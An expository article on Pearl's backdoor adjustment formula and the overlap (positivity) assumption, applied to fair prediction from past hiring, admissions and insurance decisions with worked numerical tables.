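# Backdoor adjustment for fair prediction from past decisions, and the overlap assumption

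## Past decisions, causal graphs and two kinds of overlap

Backdoor adjustment is a statistical method for estimating what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value, using records that did not come from an experiment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the rule behind it in the early 1990s. Epidemiologists use it to compare treatments that doctors did not assign at random.

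The method is also used in fair prediction. Universities, lenders and courts train predictors on records of their staff's past decisions. If the staff favored one sex or race, a predictor that fits the records well will favor it too. In *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019) used Pearl's formula to remove that preference. They fitted a model that included the sensitive attribute, then averaged over the attribute. The averaging makes sense only where the records contain the combinations of the sensitive attribute and other traits that it averages over. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity.

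### A decision record and two tasks

Take a made-up employer with a file of past applicants.

| Applicant | S: sex | X: test score | D: hired? | Y: still in the job after a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | 60 | no | (blank) |
| 2 | man | 60 | yes | yes |
| 3 | woman | 70 | yes | yes |
| 4 | man | 70 | yes | no |
| 5 | man | 50 | yes | no |

S is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that the decision should not depend on directly. X is everything else on file about a person before the decision, which is a single score here but dozens of columns in practice. D is the institution's decision, and Y is what happened afterwards.

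The employer could use this file for imitation or for forecasting. Imitation means building software that decides as the staff did, but without the dependence on sex. The target is then D, and a good imitation agrees with past decisions whether or not they were wise. Forecasting means estimating how likely an applicant is to stay a year if hired, so the target is Y under a given decision. Wang and colleagues built their method for imitation and remarked that it extends to outcomes, such as first-year grades in place of admission, "subject to availability of data". This is a significant condition, since a university has first-year grades only for the students it admitted.

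*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) similarly divides the literature on causal fairness into criteria about what would happen under a different decision and criteria about what would happen if the sensitive attribute were different.

A forecast under a given decision also differs from an ordinary risk score, which is usually built by regressing Y on X over the whole file. As *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out, such a score estimates how likely a bad outcome is under the decisions the institution has historically made. If those decisions change, the score becomes outdated. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) give the example of courts that reform bail or add pretrial services but keep the old risk model, which can then overestimate the danger. They call such forecasts "zombie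 predictions", a term they take from Koepke and Robinson.

### Causal graphs and the backdoor criterion

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. The employer's graph has X → D because the staff look at the score, S → D because they may prefer men, and S → X because women may have had less access to test preparation. The analyst makes an assumption by leaving out an arrow. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), Pearl describes a missing arrow as a claim that one variable has no direct influence on another. Such claims come from knowledge of the subject rather than from the data in the file.

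In this graph, score and hiring are associated for two reasons. High scores cause the staff to favor an applicant, and sex influences both the score and the decision (X ← S → D). The influence of sex would associate scores with hiring even if the staff never looked at scores. A path like this, which connects a cause to an effect through an arrow into the cause, is called a backdoor path. An open backdoor path creates association without causation, and the resulting distortion is called confounding.

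Pearl introduced a notation for interventions to define what an undistorted answer would be. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) explains it with ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. Days with low ice cream sales are mostly cold days, which have less crime, but shutting the shops would not change the amount of crime. The notation do(x) means fixing a variable at x, as opposed to observing it there. On the graph, this corresponds to erasing every arrow that enters the variable and keeping all the others.

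The backdoor criterion is a test of whether records alone can show the result of such an act. Pearl's definition has two parts. A set of variables Z passes the test, for a given cause and effect, if

- Z contains no descendant of the cause, meaning nothing that the cause influences directly or through other variables, and
- Z blocks every path between cause and effect that has an arrow into the cause.

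Holding a variable fixed usually blocks the paths that run through it. For example, comparing women only with women, and men only with men, blocks X ← S → D. But if two arrows on a path point into the same variable, called a collider, the path is blocked until someone holds the collider or one of its descendants fixed. For example, if hiring depends on test scores and interview performance, which are unrelated among applicants, people hired despite poor test scores will tend to have interviewed well. A study of employees would then find a link that does not exist among applicants. The same problem can arise in any dataset that contains only people who passed an earlier filter.

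The ban on descendants prevents adjustment from removing part of the effect being estimated. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure hides that part of the benefit. In a decision record, the variables the ban excludes depend on which effect is being estimated. Sex can influence test scores, so X is a descendant of S, and adjusting for X would distort an estimate of the total effect of sex on hiring. Scores do not influence sex, so adjusting for S is legitimate when estimating the effect of the score on hiring. Wang and colleagues' imitation method relies on that effect of X on D, averaging over S.

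### The adjustment formula

For any cause x, any effect y and any set z that passes the backdoor test, Pearl's formula is

P(y; do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The small letters here are placeholders, and the employer's columns will replace them below. We find how often y occurs among people with x at each value of z, then average those rates, weighting each by the share of the whole population with that value of z.

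When z is a single common cause of x and y, we derive the adjustment formula by erasing the arrow from z into x and splitting the probability of y by the values of z. This gives the sum over z of P(y | x, z) P(z | x). Without the arrow, x and z are independent, so P(z | x) is just P(z). Erasing the arrow doesn't change the distribution of z or how y depends on x and z, so P(y | x, z) and P(z) have the same values as in the original records. An ordinary comparison, P(y | x), differs only in using the original P(z | x) as weights instead of P(z).

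It can be enough to reverse a conclusion. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, discuss a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients in each arm. Open surgery succeeded in 78.0% of cases and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole procedure, in 82.6%. But open surgery went to 263 of the 343 patients with large or multiple stones, and the keyhole procedure to 270 of the 357 with small ones. Within each size open surgery did better: 93.1% against 86.7% for small stones, 73.0% against 68.8% for large. Small stones made up 51% of all cases, so the formula gives

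- open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- keyhole procedure: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

After adjusting for stone size, the success rate of open surgery is about five percentage points higher. This difference is a causal effect only if stone size blocks every backdoor path. If surgeons also kept frail patates away from open surgery, and frailty affected success, adjusting for size alone leaves a path open.

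### Potential outcomes

Much of the work on institutional decisions expresses the same ideas in terms of potential outcomes. A potential outcome Y(d) is the outcome a person would have had under decision d, whether or not anyone made that decision. The employer did not hire applicant 1 in the table, so her Y(0) is what happened, and her Y(1) is what would have happened if the employer had hired her. No file contains both for the same person. A forecast of Y under hiring is a forecast of Y(1) for everyone, including the people the employer turned away.

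Inferring Y(d) from the file requires assumptions. One is consistency, which means that the recorded outcome for someone who received decision d is that person's Y(d). Consistency can fail when one label covers several different decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues give the example of pretrial "supervised release", which means electronic monitoring in Cook County but meant counselors and social services in a Queens pilot. A column that records only "supervised release" therefore does not correspond to a single Y(d). They also assume no interference, meaning that the decision about one person does not affect other people's outcomes.

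The other assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. Among people with the same S and X, the decision must be unrelated to the potential outcomes, as if the institution had drawn lots. This fails when the decision-maker acted on something that is related to the outcome but missing from the data. Liu, Raji and colleagues give the example of a judge's impression of a defendant's demeanor. Pearl showed that the backdoor criterion is the same condition in graphical form, so an unmeasured cause of both D and Y violates both versions.

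Together these assumptions turn a question about Y(d) into a rate that an analyst can compute:

P(Y(d)=1 | s, x) = P(Y(d)=1 | D=d, s, x) = P(Y=1 | D=d, s, x)

The left-hand equality follows from the absence of unmeasured confounding, and the right-hand one follows from consistency. The last expression still requires the file to contain people with attributes s and x who received decision d.

### Attribute overlap and decision overlap

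P(y | x, z) is the fraction of people with x and z who have y. If x and z never occur together in the data, this fraction is zero over zero, which is undefined. For example, if surgeons had sent every large stone to open surgery, the data would not include the 80 patients with large stones who had the keyhole procedure. Without them, we could not compute the 68.8% or finish the calculation above.

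The formula can also be written as the sum over z of P(x, y, z) / P(x | z). Pearl, Glymour and Jewell identify the denominator as the propensity score, the probability of receiving x given z. Where this probability is zero, the expression is undefined.

Readers can easily miss the overlap assumption in Pearl's original theorem, which lists only the backdoor criterion as a premise. The assumption is in his definition of identifiability, which covers only a "positive distribution" of the observed variables, one in which every combination of values has some probability. Later authors tend to state it separately. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) lists it, under the name positivity, alongside consistency and the absence of unmeasured confounding.

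What overlap requires depends on which columns play the parts of x, y and z. For imitation, the cause is X, the effect is D and the adjustment variable is S:

P(D=1; do(x)) = Σ_s P(D=1 | s, x) P(s)

This sum, the adjusted predictor, uses a hiring rate for every group at score x, so every group has to include people with that score. We call this condition **attribute overlap**. It holds when P(x | s) > 0 for every group s and every value x that matters. The employer's file fails it at a score of 50, which only a man has. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) requires a weaker condition, that group membership is not a deterministic function of the other attributes. This excludes a file in which X always determines the group, but allows one in which only some values of X do. At those values, the sum above has a missing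 term.

For a forecast, the cause is D, the effect is Y, and S and X together form the adjustment set. The requirement becomes **decision overlap**, which means that people of every kind, in every group, have some chance of receiving the decision whose outcome we want to predict, or P(D=d | s, x) > 0. Liu, Raji and colleagues require this under both decisions, with a minimum probability somewhat above zero, because they want to compare outcomes with and without an intervention. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments* requires it only under the baseline decision, because it forecasts outcomes only under that decision. In the employer's file, none of the women with a score of 60 got the job, so the file has no data on how such women would do if hired.

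At a score of 60, imitation is possible because both sexes are present and each has a hiring rate, even if one rate is zero. The forecast for women is not possible at that score. At 50, there is a row to base the forecast for men on, but there is no hiring rate for women, which imitation needs.

Both conditions are called positivity, so they are easy to confuse. The textbook wording (every level of the treatment has a nonzero probability in every stratum) fits both, but the "treatment" is the test score in one and the hiring decision in the other. Confirming that the staff hired some people and rejected others at every score does not show whether women appear at every score. Forecasting outcomes while also averaging out S requires both kinds of overlap, because the sum then runs over P(Y=1 | D=d, s, x) for every group s.

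Either kind of gap can arise by chance or because a combination is impossible. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* calls a violation stochastic when a combination is possible but rare or absent in the data, and deterministic when it could not occur, as with a hysterectomy for someone born without a uterus. More records will eventually fill a gap that arose by chance, but not one that comes from a fixed rule, such as an employer's refusal to consider anyone below a cutoff. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* describes positivity as the only one of the three assumptions that researchers can check directly against data. This is true with one score and two groups, where they can count the records for each combination. With forty columns, almost every exact combination is unique, so the check itself requires modeling.

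### Selective labels

The blank in the table's last column is an example of selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only for people who received a particular decision. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant. Medical researchers studied the problem earlier under the name verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces that work to Begg and Greenes in 1983, who studied how estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when only selected patients get the definitive examination.

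*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist even when nobody observes them from labels that exist only if the person is accepted. Disease status is the first kind, because an untested patient still either has the disease or does not. First-year job performance is the second kind, because a rejected applicant has no first year in the job, so the missing value is a potential outcome, Y(1), that never occurred.

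Selective labels are not a problem for imitation, because the decision D is recorded for everyone. For forecasts, they make decision overlap matter. If the employer hired one in ten applicants of a certain kind, nine in ten outcomes are missing, but the outcomes of those hired can be used to predict the rest if there is no unmeasured confounding. If it hired none, there are no outcomes for that kind of applicant to learn from. Liu, Molinari and Velez study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness across groups. They obtain a single answer from selectively labeled records when selection depends only on recorded attributes and overlap holds. With no restriction on how the institution selected people, they can only narrow the trade-off to a range, and only for particular measures of accuracy and fairness.

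## University admissions: building the adjusted predictor step by step

Wang and colleagues explain their method with simulated admissions data, in which a committee's decisions depend on each applicant's sex and test score. A model fitted to these decisions gives a woman with a score of 85 a 0.67 chance of admission and a man with the same score a 0.84 chance. The adjusted predictor gives both applicants the same chance, though deciding what that chance should be is the hard part.

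### The committee's graph

The simulation has the same three arrows as the employer's file: S → X, S → D and X → D. Wang and colleagues know that these arrows are right and that none is missing because they wrote the rules that generated the data. A university working with real admissions records would have to argue for both claims.

The adjusted predictor removes the direct effect of sex on the decision (S → D), which is the committee treating women and men with equal scores differently. It keeps the committee's use of the score (X → D) and does not correct for whatever made scores differ between the sexes (S → X).

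In 2019 Wang and colleagues called this goal equal opportunity, meaning that changing an applicant's sex while keeping the score the same should not change the chance of admission. The journal version, *Adjusting Machine Learning Decisions for Equal Opportunity and Counterfactual Fairness* (Wang, Sridhar and Blei, 2023), renamed it "equal counterfactual opportunity". The longer name is less confusing because "equality of opportunity" already had another meaning in machine learning. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues) defines it as the requirement that, among people whose true outcome is positive, each group should be equally likely to get a positive prediction. This older criterion compares rates between groups and needs no causal graph.

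As in the employer's file, adjusting for S blocks the backdoor path X ← S → D and isolates how the committee used the score.

Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* gives a general rule that leads to the same choice. If the graph has no unmeasured common causes, adjusting for a variable's direct causes (its parents) is enough. The only parent of X is S. The rule still works if X stands for forty attributes instead of one score. Setting all forty at once removes every arrow into them, so it doesn't matter how they influence one another.

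### Deriving the formula

For the committee, the adjusted predictor is

f(x) = P(D=1; do(x)) = Σ_s P(D=1 | s, x) P(s)

The truncated product formula, or g-formula, in *The Effects of Interventions* is a quick way to derive such sums for any number of variables. We write the probability of a combination of sex, score and decision as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents: P(s) P(x | s) P(d | s, x). Then we delete the factor for each variable that the intervention sets. Here the intervention sets the score, so we delete P(x | s). Summing the remaining product over the sexes, with D=1, gives f(x).

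In words, f(x) is the chance that the committee would admit an applicant picked at random from the whole pool if that applicant's score were x. The chance that this applicant is a woman equals the share of women in the pool, regardless of how often women actually score x.

### The algorithm

1. Fit a model that predicts D from S and X, using the past records. Any model that gives a probability will do.
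2. Count the share of each group in the population, P(s).
3. For a new applicant with attributes x, run the fitted model once for each value of S, leaving x as it is.
4. Multiply each result by the group's share and add them up.

The university needs the sex of past applicants to fit the model and count the shares. It does not need a new applicant's sex to make a prediction, because it runs the model with both values of sex for every applicant. A woman and a man with the same x therefore get the same prediction. The university could stop asking new applicants about their sex and still use the predictor.

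The 2023 version emphasizes that the adjustment happens after fitting, with no retraining. A university can therefore keep its existing model and add the averaging. This only helps if the model takes S as an input, because otherwise there is nothing to average over.

For the score of 85, if half of the applicants are women, the sum is

f(85) = 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.755

or about 0.76. Wang and colleagues print 0.77. Rounding of the inputs cannot explain the difference, because even the largest values that round to 0.67 and 0.84 average no more than 0.76. Perhaps the simulated records contained more men than women. With 59% men, the sum comes to 0.77.

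Another possible explanation is averaging on the wrong scale. Logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no decisions, works with log-odds, which are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Averaging the log-odds of 0.67 and 0.84 and converting back gives 0.766, which rounds to 0.77. An analyst could easily make this mistake by setting sex to 0.5, halfway between the codes for women and men, in a fitted logistic regression. The formula requires averaging the probabilities themselves. Here the difference is only about one percentage point, but it grows when the groups' chances are further apart.

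### A table of 1,000 applicants

The whole calculation can be done by hand if scores are only high or low. Take these made-up records of 1,000 past applicants:

| Group | Score | Applicants | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | high | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Women | low | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Men | high | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Men | low | 200 | 80 | 0.4 |

With only four kinds of applicant, the fitted model is just the last column. Each sex makes up half of the pool, so

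- f(high) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.65
- f(low) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30

We can check the first figure by counting people. If all 1,000 applicants had scored high and the committee had decided as before, it would have admitted 50% of the 500 women and 80% of the 500 men. That is 250 plus 400, or 650 in 1,000.

The committee admitted 290 of the 400 high scorers (0.725) and 160 of the 600 low scorers (0.267). A model fitted on scores alone would learn these unadjusted rates. From them, a high score appears to raise the chance of admission by 46 percentage points, compared with 35 after adjustment. The other 11 points come from the backdoor path, because the committee favoured men, who are three quarters of the high scorers but only a third of the low scorers.

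If the university applied the adjusted predictor to the same 1,000 people, it would expect to admit these shares:

| Group | Committee | Adjusted predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 37% |
| Men | 64% | 51% |

The gap between the sexes falls from 38 points to 14. The remaining 14 points come entirely from scores. 60% of men and 20% of women scored high, and a high score raises the predicted chance of admission by 35 points (0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14). Total admissions also fall slightly, from 450 to 440. A university with a fixed number of places would therefore use the predictor to rank applicants or rescale the chances.

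The result depends on the weights. If men made up 60% of the population, f(high) would be 0.68 and f(low) would be 0.32. Everyone's chance would rise a little, but women and men with the same score would still have the same chance, as they would under any fixed weights. A university could put all the weight on men and give every high scorer 0.8 and every low scorer 0.4. It might prefer this if it thought the committee had judged men properly and marked women down.

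So equal treatment alone does not give 0.65 and 0.30. The population shares come in because the causal question is about an applicant picked at random from the pool. Wang and colleagues also prove an optimality theorem for the resulting predictor. Neither the causal question nor the theorem establishes whether the committee was too harsh on women or too generous to men, and averaging is a compromise between these two possibilities.

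### Removing sex from a fitted model

It may seem simpler to fit the model with sex included and then delete the terms that involve sex. Whether this works depends on how the analyst writes the model. Suppose a regression codes women as 0 and men as 1. The rates in the table then become

chance = 0.2 + 0.3 × high + 0.2 × man + 0.1 × man × high

Deleting the two terms with "man" leaves 0.5 for high scorers and 0.2 for low scorers, which are the women's rates. If the analyst had coded men as 0, deleting the terms with "woman" would have left the men's rates. Neither predictor uses a new applicant's sex, but the number of people admitted depends on an arbitrary choice of coding.

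Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, found a way of splitting the model for which deletion does work. Their main subject is explaining what a fitted model has learned. They write its prediction as a constant, plus a part for each attribute, plus a part for each combination of attributes. There are endless ways to divide a prediction like this, so they add a constraint that leaves only one. For the 1,000 applicants, it gives

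| Part | Women, high | Women, low | Men, high | Men, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Score | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Sex | −0.13 | −0.13 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Sex and score together | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Fitted chance | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The constant is the overall admission rate, and the score part is f(x) minus that constant. Deleting both rows that involve sex leaves 0.65 for high scorers and 0.30 for low scorers. This works only if the parts add up to the chance of admission itself. If they add up to the log-odds, deletion has the same problem as averaging log-odds.

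Hiabu and colleagues derive this result from the same graph, with a set of protected features such as gender and ethnicity in place of S. They set the remaining features with the do-operator and get the same average. A university that only wants the adjusted predictor doesn't need the full decomposition. With two groups, two runs of the model are enough, while the number of parts in the decomposition grows exponentially with the number of attributes the model combines. The decomposition also shows how much sex contributed to each prediction. For example, sex lowered the predicted chance of admission for a woman with a high score by 15 points.

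Hiabu and colleagues write that the resulting function does not use information in the protected features, "neither directly nor indirectly". This is right for scores set from outside, as the do-operator assumes, but real applicants' scores have already been influenced by their sex. As a result, the adjusted predictor would admit 37% of the women and 51% of the men, even though it treats any given score the same way for both sexes.

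### Proposition 4 and its overlap condition

Only 100 of the 500 women scored high, but their admission rate gets half of the weight in the sum for f(high). Each of them stands in for five women, while each high-scoring man stands in for fewer than two men. If no woman had scored high, we couldn't compute the sum, because the data would contain no admission rate for high-scoring women.

Wang and colleagues show in Proposition 4, in the appendix to their paper, that under their causal graph the university can compute the adjusted predictor from past records with the formula above if attribute overlap holds at every value x for which it wants a prediction. We can write this condition as P(x | s) > 0 or as P(s | x) > 0, which are equivalent by Bayes' rule as long as x occurs in the records and no group is empty.

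All four combinations occur in the table, so the condition holds there. With a finely graded test, hardly anyone scores exactly 85, but the fitted model can use neighboring scores as long as both sexes are present in that range. More detailed records make the condition harder to meet. If X includes a column for whether the applicant went to a girls' school, there is no admission rate for men who did to include in the average, because the records contain no such men.

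The proposition concerns the causal meaning of f(x). The predictor does not use a new applicant's sex simply because sex is not one of its inputs, as Lemma 3 in the same paper states. This would hold even if the graph were wrong, the shares were out of date or the model fit badly.

We can read f(x) as the chance that the committee would admit someone whose score was set to x only if the graph is right, and we cannot confirm that from the records. As Pearl explains, we can test a graph against data by checking the independences it implies, which come from missing arrows. The committee's graph has an arrow between every pair of its variables, so it implies no independences and is compatible with any admissions table.

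The causal reading requires that no hidden factor affects both scores and decisions. A school might, for example, coach its pupils for the test and also have connections on the committee. Women and men with equal scores would still get equal chances, but the 35-point gap between high and low scorers would partly reflect the school's influence, and the university would be wrong to attribute it all to the effect of scores on the committee's decisions.

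### Correcting the score as well

The adjusted predictor uses test scores without correcting them. If women score lower because they had less access to preparation, its predictions reflect that disadvantage. Wang and colleagues' second predictor corrects for the disadvantage. They described its purpose as affirmative action in 2019 and used the established name, counterfactual fairness, in 2023.

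Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have had the same distribution had the sensitive attribute been different. Everything that the attribute influences changes along with it. A woman's prediction is therefore compared with the one she would have received as a man, using the test score she would have had as a man, whereas equal counterfactual opportunity keeps her actual score. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor meets their criterion if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not influence. The adjusted predictor uses the test score, which the attribute does influence, so it generally fails the criterion.

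The corrected predictor takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Use the applicant's sex and score to infer the background factors behind the score, such as ability and effort.
2. For each sex, work out the score that someone with the same background would have had.
3. Put each of these scores into the adjusted predictor f, and average the results using the population shares of the sexes.

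Suppose women average 70 on the test and men average 76. A woman who scored 74 is four points above the women's average, so as a man she would have scored 80, four points above the men's average. If f(74) is 0.50 and f(80) is 0.62, her corrected chance is their average, 0.56. A man who scored 80 also gets 0.56, because his chance is averaged over the same two scores.

A man who scored 74 is two points below the men's average, so as a woman he would have scored 68. If f(68) is 0.38, his corrected chance is 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the woman with the same score. The university therefore has to know each new applicant's sex and treat men and women with the same score differently. It cannot satisfy both of Wang and colleagues' criteria in this case, and must decide whether the difference in average scores is a disadvantage it should make up for.

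The example assumes that a person's distance from the average for their sex would stay the same if their sex were different. Wang and colleagues make this assumption in Proposition 5, which covers the corrected predictor. They use an additive-error model, in which an attribute is the sum of a part that depends on the sensitive attribute and an error term that does not. The assumption would be wrong if, say, poor preparation lowered weak students' scores by ten points but didn't affect strong students. It can also produce impossible values. On a test with a maximum of 100, a woman who scored 98 would have scored 104 as a man. Overlap matters even when the corrected scores are possible, because f has to be available at each of them.

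Kusner and colleagues used an additive-error model to predict first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They first predicted college grades and entrance-exam scores from race and sex alone, then predicted law school grades from the differences between the actual and predicted values. The typical error was 0.918, slightly higher than the 0.894 for a model that used the original scores without race and sex, and the 0.873 for one that used the scores with race and sex. These errors measure how well each model predicts grades, so they don't show whether the differences capture what the students' scores would have been with another race or sex.

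Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that many different sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments, and they describe the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures. The table of 1,000 applicants shows how much data can leave undecided. Its scores are only high or low, so the additive model does not apply directly, and we can ask what we can learn from the records without it.

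If nothing confounds the effect of sex on scores, then 20 in every 100 applicants would score high as women, and 60 would score high as men. If the 20 who would score high as women would all score high as men too, then 40 of the other 80 would do better as men, which is half of them. If none of the 20 would, then 60 of the 80 would do better as men, which is three quarters. The records fit both possibilities and everything in between, because nobody takes the test as both a woman and a man.

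For a woman with a low score, the corrected chance of admission is 0.39 if the answer is half and 0.43 if it is three quarters, compared with 0.30 from the adjusted predictor. For a woman with a high score, the corrected chance could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.65. The bottom of that range requires that every high-scoring woman would have scored low as a man, which few people would believe. Ruling it out takes a judgment about how sex affects test scores, and more admissions records would not help.

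## Insurance prices and three public datasets: averaging the attribute out or leaving it out

A university that wants to keep sex out of its decisions could fit its model without that attribute, an approach computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. The resulting attribute-blind predictor gives women and men with the same score the same chance, as the adjusted predictor does, but it doesn't require the university to record anyone's sex. For the 1,000 applicants in the admissions table, the attribute-blind predictor gives the unadjusted rates of 0.725 for high scorers and 0.267 for low scorers, while the adjusted predictor gives 0.65 and 0.30.

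### How a test score stands in for sex

Both predictors average the committee's admission rates for women and men. The adjusted predictor weights each rate by the group's share of the whole pool, P(s). The attribute-blind predictor weights it by the group's share of the people with that score, P(s | x):

P(D=1 | x) = Σ_s P(D=1 | s, x) P(s | x)

Nobody chooses these weights. Women and men contribute to the overall admission rate at each score in proportion to their numbers. Women are a quarter of the high scorers and two thirds of the low scorers, so

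- high: 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.725
- low: 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.267

The committee preferred men, and a high scorer is probably a man. The blind predictor therefore predicts better outcomes for high scorers partly because high scores are evidence of being male. This is the proxy effect, in which a permitted attribute partly substitutes for a prohibited one.

High-scoring women have a better chance of admission under the blind predictor than under the adjusted one, because the blind predictor gives the male admission rate three quarters of the weight at that score. But four fifths of the women scored low, and their chance is lower. Overall, the blind predictor would admit 36% of women and 54% of men, compared with 37% and 51% for the adjusted predictor.

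The difference is modest because one test score is a weak clue to sex. If the university also feeds in first names, a flexible model can learn almost as much from them as from a column for sex, and it will predict about 0.5 for high-scoring women and 0.8 for high-scoring men, just as the committee did. Leaving out S therefore achieves least when the records are most detailed. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) describe this limit mathematically in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, where the blind prediction should approximate the full prediction well when the other attributes almost determine the sensitive one.

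One response is to leave out S and everything correlated with it. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, argue that this is unlikely to work for race in the United States, because nearly all inputs to predictive algorithms are correlated with race. Leaving out every correlated input would also discard useful information. Lindholm and colleagues contrast two attributes that a health insurer might record. Native language can be closely tied to ethnicity but have little influence on claims, so it serves mainly as a proxy. Diabetes may also be more common in some ethnic groups, but it raises health costs itself, so an insurer would want to keep it and remove only the part of its apparent effect that comes from ethnicity.

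Economists proposed averaging out the sensitive attribute to remove proxy effects well before Wang and colleagues did. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) developed such a method and tested it on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to choose unemployed people for job-search help. Lindholm and colleagues consider the procedure essentially the same as theirs. Pope and Sydnor say it maintains accuracy relative to banning contentious variables, such as zip codes and credit scores. This is a more cautious claim than saying it beats a model that leaves out only the sensitive attribute.

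### Discrimination-free insurance prices

The admissions model is trained on D, the committee's decisions, and any effect of sex on D is a preference that the university wants to remove. An insurer's model is instead trained on Y, the claims that customers actually made. If women of a given age claim more than men of that age, the difference in cost may be real. The insurer averages over sex because the law or society has decided that customers should not pay for that difference individually.

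Lindholm and colleagues distinguish three prices. The best-estimate price is the expected claim given everything on file, E[Y | s, x]. The unawareness price is E[Y | x], the insurance version of the attribute-blind predictor. Their discrimination-free price is

h(x) = Σ_s E[Y | s, x] P(s)

which is the adjusted predictor with claims in place of admissions. Data scientists may also recognize it as a partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001 to show how a fitted model's predictions vary with one of its inputs.

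They illustrate the prices with a made-up health insurance portfolio in which most smokers are women:

| Group | Policies | Claims | Claims per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, smokers | 133 | 32 | 0.241 |
| Men, smokers | 24 | 4 | 0.167 |
| Women, non-smokers | 131 | 28 | 0.214 |
| Men, non-smokers | 301 | 48 | 0.159 |

The blind price, which ignores sex, is based on 0.229 expected claims per policy for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker, a difference of 0.053. But smoking adds only 0.027 claims per policy among women and 0.007 among men, so the surcharge for smokers is about twice what smoking adds among women and about seven times what it adds among men. The rest of the surcharge arises because women claim more and make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers.

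Women hold 264 of the 589 policies, or 44.8%. If the women's claim rate gets this weight at both smoking levels and the men's rate gets the rest, the expected claims are 0.200 for a smoker and 0.184 for a non-smoker. The difference of 0.016 lies between the difference for women and the difference for men. The price for smokers depends heavily on the male smokers, whose rate gets 55% of the weight but is based on only 24 policies and four claims.

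Women account for 53.6% of the claims in this portfolio but would pay 47.8% of the premiums under the blind price and 45.7% under the adjusted one. Under the adjusted price, they would still pay slightly more per policy than men, 0.192 against 0.185, because more of them smoke. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it describes this premium as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of sensitive attributes. The adjustment removes the insurer's use of smoking as a clue to sex, but if sex influences smoking and smoking influences claims, that indirect effect stays in the price.

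A larger simulation by Lindholm and colleagues shows the proxy effect more clearly. They generated 100,000 policies with three types of claim. One type covered costs related to giving birth and affected only women aged 20 to 40. Smoking had no influence on these claims, but 80% of smokers were women. When they trained a neural network without the customers' sex, it charged smokers more for birth-related costs.

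The blind price can also understate the effect of smoking. When Lindholm and colleagues assumed instead that only 20% of smokers were women, the blind price for smokers fell below the adjusted price. Smokers were now more likely to be men, who had lower expected costs, and this offset part of the effect of smoking itself in the network's price. An insurer cannot tell whether leaving out sex will overstate or understate the importance of smoking unless it knows what share of its smokers are women.

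### The weights and the total premium

For Lindholm and colleagues, the important step is to use the same weights at every x. They define a price as free of indirect discrimination if it is the expected claim in some hypothetical portfolio where S and the attributes used for pricing are independent. The share of each value of S in the actual portfolio is the obvious choice of weights and matches Pearl's formula, but the definition allows others.

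The choice matters because an insurer has to collect enough to pay its claims. The best-estimate and blind prices both produce the right total on average, but the adjusted price generally does not. In the smoking example, the adjusted price brings in enough to pay 110.77 claims, but there were 112. Likewise, in the admissions table, the adjusted chance of admission averages 44%, but the committee admitted 45% of applicants.

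These shortfalls come from an interaction between S and X. The committee favored men by 30 points among high scorers and by 20 points among low scorers, and high scorers were mostly men. This led to extra admissions, some of which are lost when averaging with equal weights at both scores. If the committee had favored men by the same number of points at every score, the adjusted predictor would have matched the total exactly.

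Lindholm and colleagues suggest three corrections. Applied to the admissions table, they give

| Correction | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 0.300 |
| Add 0.01 for everyone | 0.660 | 0.310 |
| Multiply by 0.45/0.44 | 0.665 | 0.307 |
| Give men 54.2% of the weight | 0.663 | 0.308 |

All three methods bring the average to 0.45 and still treat women and men with the same score alike. The first spreads the shortfall evenly, but it can produce negative prices when an insurer has to subtract. The second makes people with higher predictions contribute more.

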